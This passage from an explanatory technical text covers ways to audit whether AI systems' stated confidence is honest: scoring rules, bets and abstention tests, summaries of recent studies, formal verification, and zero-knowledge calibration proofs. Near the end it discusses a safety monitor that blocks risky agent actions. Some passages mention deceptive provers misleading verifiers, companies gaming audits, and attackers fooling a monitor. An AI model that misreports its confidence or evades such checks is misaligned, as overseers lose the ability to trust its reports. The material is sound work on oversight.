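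The tolerance makes short records less informative. One suitable tolerance for *T* claims is *T*^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 claims but about 0.24 for 300. With 300 claims, an assistant that said 90% every time and was right 78% of the time would have a smooth calibration error of 0.12, well within the tolerance.

Approximate truthfulness removes most of an informed forecaster's reason to lie, but does not stop an ignorant one from achieving a low calibration error.

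### Scores that reward honesty

A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their actual probability. The Brier score is an example. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster says *r*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. Because the score treats each forecast separately, a forecaster can't use later forecasts to correct an earlier imbalance. In the example with ten dry days followed by ten that are certain to be wet, each forecast of 50% for a wet day adds 0.25 to the total score, while a forecast of 100% adds nothing.

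The Brier score can't separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts, because it also depends on how predictable the events are. A forecaster who correctly says 50% before coin tosses scores 0.25, while a miscalibrated one who says 80% before events that are sure to happen gets a better score, 0.04. An auditor who doesn't know how predictable the events are can't choose a pass mark that accepts the first forecaster and rejects the second.

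Adding a pass mark can also remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose an auditor pays a forecaster only if their Brier score on a single event is below 0.05. A forecaster who believes the event has a 70% chance will fail if they report 70%, because they will score 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If they report 80% instead, they will score 0.04 if the event happens, so by their own estimate they have a 70% chance of being paid.

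## Testing whether stated confidence matches behaviour

An auditor can test whether an assistant acts as confident as it claims to be by comparing its stated probability with something else it does. This often requires no answer key, because the auditor only checks whether the two are consistent. Outcome data can show that 90% of the assistant's "90% sure" claims come true, but not whether the assistant acts as if it were 90% sure.

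### What an auditor can compare

When the assistant in the first section said it was 90% sure that the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648, the 90% was its verbal confidence. An auditor can compare it with three other measures:

| Measure | How the auditor gets it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | Ask for a number | Text replies |
| Sampling-based confidence | Ask the same question many times and count how often the answer is the same | Text replies, with some randomness in how the model generates them |
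| Token-level confidence | Read the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer | Token probabilities, which many commercial systems don't reveal |
| Choices | Offer a bet, or a chance to abstain or ask for help | Text replies |

None of these is simply the model's "true belief". Sampling-based confidence depends on the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same answer every time, so this confidence is 100% even if the answer is a guess. The auditor also has to decide which answers count as the same.

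Token-level confidence measures the probability of a particular wording. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to "1648" and 0.4 to "In 1648", it gives the date a combined probability of 0.9, which neither figure shows. The confidence score also depends on how researchers account for answer length. An answer made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.36, but many researchers use the geometric mean, which is 0.6.

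Choices depend on what the agent wants as well as on how sure it is.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examined the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. The activations explained 39% of the variation in its verbal confidence and 58% of the variation in its token-level confidence, and much of the variation they explained in one measure was unrelated to the other. The study therefore describes both measures as "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state. But the activations were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so that state did not contain accurate probabilities.

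### What a bet reveals

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a claim is true and nothing otherwise. An agent that gives the claim a probability *p* expects a profit of *p* − *q* from buying the ticket at price *q*. If the agent maximises expected payoff, buys at 0.60 and refuses at 0.70, then *p* lies between 0.60 and 0.70. This contradicts a stated probability of 0.95, which would give the refused ticket an expected profit of 0.25. An auditor can narrow the range further by offering more prices.

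But the agent may care more about losses than about gains. Suppose it counts each unit lost as *w* units. It will then buy the ticket when

*p*(1 − *q*) ≥ *w*(1 − *p*)*q*

The same two choices now imply different probabilities, depending on *w*:

| Weight on losses, *w* | Probability implied by buying at 0.60 and refusing at 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
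| 10 | 0.94 to 0.96 |

An agent that is 95% sure and counts losses ten times as heavily as gains would make these choices. If the auditor knows only that *w* is at least 1, the purchase still shows that *p* is at least 0.60, but the refusal sets no upper limit on *p*. It shows only that the agent is less than 95% sure or counts losses more than eight times as heavily as gains.

Comparing an agent's confidence in two claims doesn't require knowing *w*. If the agent buys a ticket on one claim at 0.70 and refuses a ticket with the same price and payout on another, it is more confident in the first, provided that it weighs losses the same way both times and isn't choosing at random. If it stated 95% for both, its choices contradict its stated confidence.

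The auditor can also remove *w* by letting the agent choose between winning a prize if the claim is true and winning the same prize in a random draw with an 80% chance of success. An agent that wants the prize and is 95% sure of the claim should choose the claim, however much it dislikes losing. This still assumes that the agent treats a stated 80% as 80%. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted a model of choice to a gambling task and found that five language models distorted probabilities more than human participants did.

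An assistant may also refuse every bet, or imaginary money may not affect its choices. The auditor can detect a blanket refusal by offering a ticket at 0.01 on a claim that the assistant rates as nearly certain.

Experiments suggest that bets contain useful information even when they can't be converted into exact probabilities. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) was a pilot study in which models bet a fictional currency. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and very small bets were much less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts and asked how likely they were to succeed. It grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, looked for a confidence threshold that separated accepted from declined contracts, and estimated each model's aversion to risk. An auditor could do the same on one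 set of questions and then test the model's stated confidence on another.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices varied as if they depended on a degree of belief, but did not always match the choice implied by their stated probability and the decision rule in the prompt. Among the paper's three example models, GPT-5.6 Terra came closer to following the rule than Qwen3 32B or Gemma 3 4B.

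### Whether confidence drives abstention

Abstention tests score answers as in the first section, with 1 point for a right answer, −*c* for a wrong one and 0 for declining. An agent that maximises expected points should answer when its confidence is at least *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 80% for a penalty of 4, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. The models abstained about as rarely at high penalties as at low ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was about 51% at penalties of 10 or more. Given that confidence, it should have abstained on almost every question, but its decisions followed from its stated confidence only 19% of the time, compared with 40% for Gemini-3-Flash.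 Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The stated numbers were still useful. When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold rule to GPT-5-nano's stated confidence, its average score rose from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. They caution that the model's decisions may have matched an internal probability that its stated confidence did not reflect.

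#### The causal study

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in March 2026, found a much closer connection between confidence and abstention. It tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. The models first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain, which gave the researchers a measure of confidence that the option couldn't influence. The models then received the same questions with the option to abstain.

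GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token-level confidence from the first round, which the researchers had calibrated on other questions, predicted these decisions much better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers calculated the average difference between Gemma's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference as Gemma answered 500 of the questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without any change to its activations, 66.5% with the largest change towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the largest change towards high confidence.

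This is good evidence that something in those activations controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so their adjustment could have directly changed Gemma's tendency to abstain. The same problem affects their estimate that shifts in confidence account for 67% of the effect, because those shifts include changes in the probability of abstaining.

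In the last part of the study, the models were told to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. Higher thresholds made GPT-4o abstain more, but it was very cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

These results may be compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because a model can abstain on the questions it is least sure about without becoming more cautious as the penalty rises. The causal study gave the models a threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues gave them a penalty from which they had to work out the threshold. The two studies also used different models, so it's unclear which difference matters most.

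Abstention also depended on the prompt and the model. With the original wording, Gemma almost never abstained at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They left out a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

#### Confidence in an answer and readiness to commit to it

Researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare how well different kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to have higher confidence.

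Suppose an assistant gives three right answers at 90%, 90% and 70% confidence, and two wrong ones at 90% and 60%. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in three pairs, lower confidence in one and the same confidence in two, so the AUROC is (3 + 2 × 0.5)/6, or about 0.67.

AUROC uses only the order of the stated confidences, so it doesn't measure calibration. An assistant that states 99% confidence in its right answers and 98% in its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, even though it is badly overconfident about the wrong ones. An assistant that always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

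AUROC can also measure how well confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer or abstain. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence, and only later let them withdraw the answer. The first tests used two sets of questions and four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B). In all eight combinations, ratings on a ten-step verbal scale predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. For token-level confidence, the difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.14. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern for verbal confidence.

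A less interesting explanation for this is that the model simply abstains whenever its verbal confidence is low. Verbal confidence would then predict abstention well even if it contained only imperfect information about correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that token-level confidence could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention but predicted correctness barely better than chance. A model can therefore act consistently on its stated confidence even if that confidence is not a good guide to whether it is right.

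### Audits of small models

Most of the detailed audits have tested small models, so their results may not apply to the largest ones. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) audited open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in May 2026. It used five sets of questions and five prompt variants, with 500 questions for each combination.

On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question, the five main models had much larger expected calibration errors (ECE) for verbal than for token-level confidence:

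| Model | Verbal ECE, percentage points | Token-level ECE, percentage points | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70.7 | 12.5 | 58.2 | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.5 | 8.5 | 54.0 | 22.7% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 60.8 | 19.2 | 41.6 | 29.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 67.3 | 31.5 | 35.8 | 25.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.3 | 49.7 | 28.6 | 15.7% |

Average verbal confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. On the four easier tests, the difference between the two errors was usually close to zero or negative, so small models don't always do worse when they state their confidence in words.

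Some replies contained no usable confidence number. With one paraphrased prompt, Mistral-7B gave a usable number in only 0.2%, 0.6% and 4.6% of replies on three of the tests. With three other prompts, the share ranged from 29% to 100%. Averaging over all the prompts would have given a rate of 60% to 70% and hidden the near-total failure of one prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated verbal ECE only for combinations in which at least 80% of replies were usable. This rule is reasonable, but it means the ECE describes only prompts that usually produced a usable number.

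The scoring software can also create failures. When a prompt asked the models to reason before choosing an option, a program that read only the first character of each reply reduced their measured accuracy on one test by between 72% and 88%. Searching the same replies for the final answer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

In August 2026, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu) audited the on-device model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers. On factual questions, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8% and its AUROC was 0.471, slightly worse than chance. Its ECE was 70.1 percentage points. Because its confidence hardly varied, the ECE is little more than the gap between 98.8% and its accuracy, and would have been much smaller on easier questions. The low AUROC is the more serious problem, because it means the stated confidence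 doesn't help a user tell which answers to trust.

Pandey and colleagues also tried to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones using 15 features a user could see, such as length and hedging, but the AUROC was only 0.55. Apple's interface doesn't provide token probabilities, so they sampled five answers to each question and checked whether they agreed. This raised the AUROC from 0.529 to 0.749 on trivia questions and from 0.519 to 0.789 on mathematics problems, but it requires running the model several times per question.

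### Training a model to report its own consistency

If repeated sampling is informative but takes a lot of compute, a developer could try to train a model to state the result without sampling. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this with Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none correct to 95% for all ten.

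The study set its method and success criteria before testing, and the attempt failed by those criteria. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The method kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. But this removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model learned to output 95% confidence almost every time.

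Training on all 2,000 questions raised the AUROC to 0.774. Training with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not just from practice with the format. However, the retrained model had learned to sort its answers into two groups, with a stated confidence of almost always 95% or 5%. These numbers were still too extreme, since 77.1% of the answers given at 95% confidence were right, as were 22.3% of those given at 5%. The model's accuracy on trivia questions also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%.

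The study labels this second result exploratory because the method was changed after the first one failed. The training targets also required an answer key, because they counted correct answers and not just matching ones. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would have a sampling-based confidence of 100% but a target of 5%.

### The same answer can have different confidence

The text before an answer can greatly change the answer's token-level confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its verbal confidence and its correctness label fixed, changed only the text before the answer, and measured the answer's token probabilities.

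The average token-level confidence was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. One likely reason is that a model shown only a question is likely to reply in a full sentence, so a bare "1648" is an improbable way to begin. In Kim and Kang's experiments, most of the change came from the instructions and little from where the answer began.

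The ranking of answers by token-level confidence also changed. The AUROC for token-level confidence was 0.568 when the token probabilities were read after the question alone and 0.757 when they were read after the original prompt, while the AUROC for verbal confidence remained 0.702. Which measure better separated right answers from wrong ones therefore depended on where the researcher read the token probabilities. By ECE, the better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

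Verbal confidence has a similar weakness. Kim and Kang gave models an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models' confidence in a correct answer changed with its wording. They barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and tended to favour their own mistakes.

An auditor can also ask a model whether its answer is true and read the probability it gives to the word "True". Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared this with the average token probability of the answer in models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen-7B, asking raised the AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 on science questions. For TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), asking lowered the AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363 on questions about common misconceptions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same questions, the AUROC from asking was 0.548 with one wording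 of the request and 0.620 with another.

The claim "the model is 90% confident" is therefore incomplete. An auditor could check the claim "this version of the model gives 90% when this prompt is used to request a percentage immediately after its answer".

### Confidence from defending an answer

Another way to measure confidence is to see whether an answer survives questioning. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, propose a procedure called prover-verifier deliberation. It is modelled on interactive proofs but uses ordinary language models for both roles:

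1. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that the verifier can check separately.
2. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim that seems weakest.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again.
4. The answer counts as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

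For the answer "1648", the prover might claim that the Peace of Westphalia ended the war and that the parties signed its treaties in October 1648. The verifier could object that France and Spain kept fighting until 1659. The prover would then have to explain why historians treat that as a separate war.

Sedoc and colleagues tested the procedure on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The procedure marked 77% of the answers as high-confidence, and 84.2% of those were right, compared with 52.2% of the others. A system could therefore state 84% for the high-confidence answers, but there were only about 150 of them, so the true figure could be from about 78% to 89%.

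The procedure needed about three model calls per question. Asking Sonnet for eight independent answers took more calls but was more precise. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and the shared answer was right 91.5% of the time. The two methods made somewhat different mistakes. In a stricter version of the procedure, where the verifier had to make at least one challenge, it did not endorse 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed. Both methods indicated high confidence on 54% of the questions, and 96.3% of those answers were right.

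On Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair of models produced a misleading signal. Only 15.2% of the high-confidence answers were right, compared with 22.3% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku accepted the hardest answers because it didn't know enough to challenge them. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, 59.0% of the high-confidence answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the others.

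Sedoc and colleagues suggest that such a reversal can warn users that a problem is too hard for the verifier, even without an answer key. But measuring the reversal requires knowing which answers are right. The procedure also assumes that the prover honestly defends its best answer. It has none of the formal guarantees of an interactive proof, so a deceptive prover might mislead the verifier.

### An audit specification

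The specification below tests whether an assistant's decisions to answer or abstain match its verbal confidence, when a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. It fixes every choice in advance because an auditor who chooses the prompt or the scoring rule after seeing the results can often find a combination that makes a model pass or fail.

| Item | What the auditor fixes before the audit |
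|---|---|
| System | The exact version of the model and its settings, including temperature |
| Confidence prompt | The full wording, which asks for a percentage immediately after the answer |
| Choice prompt | The full wording, in a new session that shows the question, the assistant's answer and the points, but not its stated confidence |
| Parser | A program that extracts the percentage and the choice, tested by hand on replies that are not part of the audit |
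| Sample | Random questions from a named collection, until 100 answers have a stated confidence of at least 90% and 100 have at most 70%, with a limit of 5,000 questions |
| Mismatch | Abstaining at 90% or more, or answering at 70% or less |
| Unusable replies | An unusable choice counts as a mismatch. If more than 5% of the confidence replies are unusable, the assistant fails |
| Threshold | The assistant fails if either group has 11 or more mismatches |
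| Error rate | At most about 2.3% for an assistant whose true mismatch rate is 5% or less in both groups |

If the true mismatch rate is 15% in either group, the assistant will fail at least 90% of the time. These figures assume that mismatches on different questions are independent.

The penalty of 4 points puts the threshold for answering at 80%. Leaving out answers with a stated confidence between 70% and 90% makes the test less sensitive to the assistant's attitude to risk. An assistant that is 90% sure should answer even if it counts losses twice as heavily as gains. Without the low-confidence group, an assistant that never abstains would pass.

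To cover other wordings, the auditor has to choose them in advance and adjust the threshold. Three pairs of prompts produce six groups of 100 answers. Raising the threshold from 11 to 12 mismatches keeps the chance of wrongly failing the assistant below 3%, but lowers the chance of detecting a 15% mismatch rate in one group to about 84%.

Some assistants may never give enough low-confidence answers to test. Apple's on-device model, whose stated confidence averages 98.8%, might reach the limit of 5,000 questions before filling the low-confidence group. The auditor should decide beforehand whether this counts as a failure, and report it separately from a mismatch, because it means the assistant's stated confidence varies too little to test.

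## Proofs about the system that produces the number

Most of the checks so far use only a system's answers. A checker who can also see inside the system, including a neural network's weights or the rules that connect the system's parts, can prove claims about inputs that nobody has tried. Model checkers do this for PCTL claims about Markov chains, but somebody has to write the chain first. A network's weights already define exactly how it turns an input into a confidence, so a checker can work from them directly.

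### Proving that confident answers are stable

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to classify loan applicants as good or bad risks. The network gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the larger of the two. The bank cannot prove that a tiny change to an application never reverses the decision, because this is false for any network that uses both classes when features such as income vary continuously. Two almost identical applicants on opposite sides of the boundary between the classes get different answers.

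Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, weaken the requirement so that it covers only confident answers. A network meets it for a confidence threshold *κ* and a tolerance *ε* if, for every pair of inputs *x* and *x*′ that differ by at most *ε* in each feature,

conf(*x*) > *κ* implies class(*x*) = class(*x*′)

The network may still change its answer near a boundary, as long as its confidence there is no higher than *κ*.

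Verification software normally checks a claim about one run of a network, but this claim compares two. The method therefore treats two copies of the network as one larger network:

1. Give each copy its own input, and require the two inputs to be within *ε* of each other.
2. Require the first copy's confidence to be above *κ*.
3. Require the two copies to choose different classes.
4. Ask a solver whether any pair of inputs meets all these conditions.

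If no pair does, the claim is true for every possible input. Otherwise the solver returns a pair as a counterexample.

#### Approximating the confidence

The solver, Marabou, works with functions made of straight pieces. The neurons in these networks qualify, because each outputs either its input or zero, whichever is larger. Softmax, the formula that turns the network's final scores into probabilities, does not. For *n* classes with scores *z*₁ to *zₙ*, the probability of class *i* is

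1 / (1 + e^−(*zᵢ* − *L*)), where *L* = ln Σ e^*zⱼ* over the other classes *j*

If *m* is the highest score among the other classes, *L* lies between *m* and *m* + ln(*n* − 1). Substituting these limits for *L* gives upper and lower bounds on the probability. The remaining curve is S-shaped, so Athavale and colleagues replace it with 35 line segments that differ from it by at most *δ* = 0.005.

For example, if the three scores are 3, 1 and −5, the true confidence is 0.8805. The upper bound is 0.8808 and the lower bound is 0.787. The method uses the lower bound, so it can underestimate the confidence by up to

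(*n* − 2) / (√(*n* − 1) + 1)² + 2*δ*

To certify a threshold *κ*, the checker has to prove the claim for the approximate network at *κ* minus this error. Ignoring the small 2*δ*, the error is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. The proof also requires the approximate confidence to be above 0.5, so the method cannot certify any threshold with ten classes. Athavale and colleagues limit it to between two and five classes. For a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, the error would be about 0.99.

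#### What they proved

The networks tested had up to 50 neurons and were trained on four public datasets. For one trained on German credit records, verification proved that answers above 75% confidence are stable and found counterexamples below 70%.

The same method can test fairness by requiring the two inputs to differ in a sensitive attribute and be close in everything else. For a network that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, Athavale and colleagues certified that a defendant's ethnicity never changes an answer given with more than 99.9% confidence. They also found a counterexample at 96.9% and could not settle the range in between. The proof took almost three hours, while the counterexamples took less than half a minute each.

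These proofs cover every input, which no sample of test cases can do, but they don't show that the confidence is justified. The German credit network was right only 71% of the time. A network that called every applicant a good risk with 99% confidence would pass at any threshold, and so would one that was never confident enough for the condition to apply. The bank also has to choose a tolerance that matches the changes it cares about, and to run the same network that the checker verified.

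### Calibration when somebody alters the inputs

An attacker can ruin a system's calibration without changing any of its answers. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) made tiny changes to a standard image classifier's input images. Every predicted label stayed the same, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 3.7% to 47.2%.

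To limit such damage, they start from two guarantees about each image. No change up to a given size, called the radius, can alter the predicted label, and no such change can move the confidence outside a known range. They obtain both by Gaussian smoothing, which runs the network on many copies of the image with random noise added (100,000 in their experiments) and combines the results. The guarantees are therefore statistical. They apply to the smoothed system rather than the original network, so a developer who certifies the smoothed system also has to deploy it.

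The worst possible Brier score follows from the confidence ranges. The attacker can't change which answers are right, so the most harmful attack lowers the confidence of every right answer to the bottom of its range and raises the confidence of every wrong answer to the top of its range. Suppose a system gives a right answer at 0.9, with a range of 0.8 to 0.95, and a wrong answer at 0.6, with a range of 0.5 to 0.7. Its Brier score is (0.1² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.185 without an attack and at most (0.2² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.265 with one.

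The worst ECE is harder to find, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. For example, a bin might hold one right and one wrong answer, each with a confidence that can range from 0.6 to 0.8. The worst attack on the Brier score moves the right answer to 0.6 and the wrong one to 0.8. Average confidence is then 0.7 and accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.2. Moving both answers to 0.8 raises the ECE to 0.3. With several bins, the attacker can also raise the ECE by moving an answer from one bin to another.

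Emde and colleagues express this as an optimisation problem whose unknowns are each answer's confidence and bin, and solve it approximately. The result is an estimate, not a proven limit. It may be too low because the solver can miss the worst combination, or too high because the ranges can be wider than any real attack could achieve.

On a dataset of small images in ten classes, the estimated worst-case ECE was about 11% at a radius of 0.05 and 56% at a radius of 1. Training the network on images altered to harm its calibration reduced the error at radius 1 to 47%, but the network's confidence could still be nearly useless. These figures leave out every image whose label could change within the radius. Even the exact bound on the Brier score applies only to the labelled images in the dataset and small changes to them, not to images from a new camera or a different kind of picture.

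### Proving calibration without revealing the model

Companies seldom give auditors their models' weights. If an auditor sends test questions instead, the company could answer them with a better-calibrated model than the one it sells. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that hidden information has some property without revealing anything else about it. The verifier doesn't need the predictor's circuit, unlike in the interactive proofs of consistency described earlier.

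The auditor first publishes a set of labelled reference cases, the number of confidence bins and a tolerance, such as 0.1. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The company commits to its model by sending a cryptographic message that fixes the weights without disclosing them.
2. For each reference case, the company proves that a hidden confidence and a hidden answer are what the committed model produces.
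3. It proves that it has put each case in the right bin, and adds up the confidences and the correct answers in each bin, still in hidden form.
4. It proves that the gap between average confidence and accuracy is within the tolerance in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passes.

The ECE is a weighted average of these gaps, so it is within the tolerance as well.

A company can always complete the proof if its model passes, but it cannot produce a convincing proof if its model fails, even by departing from the procedure. The auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond what the result implies, even by cheating. These guarantees all depend on the security of the underlying cryptographic methods.

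The time and communication required depend on the size of the model. On a laptop, a small network that predicts people's incomes took 0.73 seconds and 4.84 megabytes of communication per reference case. For ResNet-50, an image network, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes. With 1,000 reference cases, that is about 12 minutes for the income network and almost four days for ResNet-50. The models behind current AI assistants are far larger than ResNet-50.

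#### What the auditor still has to trust

The proof holds exactly for the reference cases, but they are only a sample, so the result is still subject to chance, like any measured ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at 90% confidence, its accuracy on those answers will differ from 90% by more than a tolerance of 0.1 about 4% of the time.

The reference cases have to include the kinds of case on which the model might be miscalibrated. The more cases Rabanser and colleagues removed from a region where they had deliberately lowered a model's confidence, the less likely the audit was to detect the problem. A company that sees the cases before committing could train its model on them, so the auditor should publish them only after the company has committed. In another version of the protocol, the company supplies the reference data and keeps them hidden. This is less work for the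 auditor, who then has to trust the company to choose representative cases.

Finally, the proof only covers the committed model, and the company could serve its customers with a different one. The company can rule this out by attaching to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. But at the estimated speed for ResNet-50, a customer might wait several minutes for each answer.

### Combining the parts of a system

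AI products usually have several components, and a claim about the whole product has to combine claims about each of them. Suppose one safeguard fails with probability 0.02 and another with probability 0.03. The chance that both fail depends on how their failures are related:

| Event | If failures are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards fail | 0.0006 | 0 | 0.02 |
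| At least one fails | 0.0494 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The same inputs might defeat both safeguards, but the two can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. The sound upper bound on the probability that both fail is therefore 0.02, which is 33 times the figure for independent failures.

A developer who wants a better bound can test the second safeguard on inputs that the first failed on. If the second fails on at most 30% of those, the chance of both failing is at most 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, without assuming independence.

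#### An agent that sends a file

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies such bounds to AI agents that use software tools. A monitor intercepts each action, calculates the highest possible probability that it would break a security rule, and blocks it if that probability reaches a limit.

In their example, an employee asks an agent to remove sensitive information from file A, add the contents of file B and send the result to an outside company. The monitor has three probabilities:

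- File A contains sensitive information: 0.9.
- File B contains sensitive information: 0.2.
- The redaction tool fails: 0.1.

The agent leaks information if file B is sensitive, or if file A is sensitive and the redaction fails. If these events are independent, the probability that file A is sensitive and the redaction fails is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. Without independence, the redaction might fail only when file A is sensitive, which raises the 0.09 probability to 0.1. Those failures might also occur only when file B is clean, in which case the probability of a leak is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the sound upper bound. A company that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would block this one if it used the sound bound, but allow it if it assumed independence.

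The exact calculation takes the linear program used to check coherence and adds the objective of maximizing the probability of a leak over all joint distributions that fit the given probabilities. As before, the number of unknowns can double with each new fact.

For speed, Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They require these numbers to meet conditions that every joint distribution meets. For example, the average square of any weighted sum of the facts (coded 0 or 1) can't be negative. Some sets of numbers meet the conditions without coming from any distribution, so the calculated maximum may be higher than the true one but never lower. The monitor may therefore block too much, but it won't allow an action that the exact calculation would block.

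The fast method was tested on recorded agent tasks with randomly generated probabilities, and compared with the exact bound on tasks small enough to compute it. The fast method blocked every action that the exact bound would have blocked, and at most about 2% of its blocks were unnecessary. It took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

On one set of tasks with a 20% risk limit, a simulation that assumed independence missed 40% of the actions that the exact bound would have blocked. This simulation also drew each probability at random from its possible range. When it used the highest value in each range instead, it missed about 4% at that limit and 17% at a limit of 50%. A missed action is one whose risk could reach the limit, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would have leaked anything.

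#### Where the bounds become too loose

Sound bounds widen quickly over long tasks. If an agent merges 50 files and each has a 2% chance of being sensitive, the chance that the result is sensitive could be anything from 2% to 100%. If the files were independent, it would be 64%. A monitor that used only the upper bound would block the agent from sending the merged file.

Information about how the facts are related can narrow the range. Suppose two files each have a 20% chance of being sensitive. The chance that at least one is sensitive is at most 40%. If the two are positively correlated, perhaps because they come from the same folder, the chance that both are sensitive is at least 4%, so the upper bound falls to 36%.

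#### What the monitor takes for granted

Any error in the numbers a proof starts from carries over to its conclusion. The 0.9 for file A is itself a probability stated by a classifier that may be miscalibrated. An engineer can bound a tool's failure rate by testing it, but the bound has its own error rate. If ten bounds each hold with 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten hold at once can be as low as 50%.

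Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers can't make the tools fail more often, and they leave testing that assumption to others. It is a strong assumption for a monitor meant to resist attackers, who could write a document specifically to fool the classifier. Somebody also has to describe in advance how every tool affects sensitive data, which is easy for a command that copies a file but harder for the programs that many agents write and run themselves.

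### A calculus of trust

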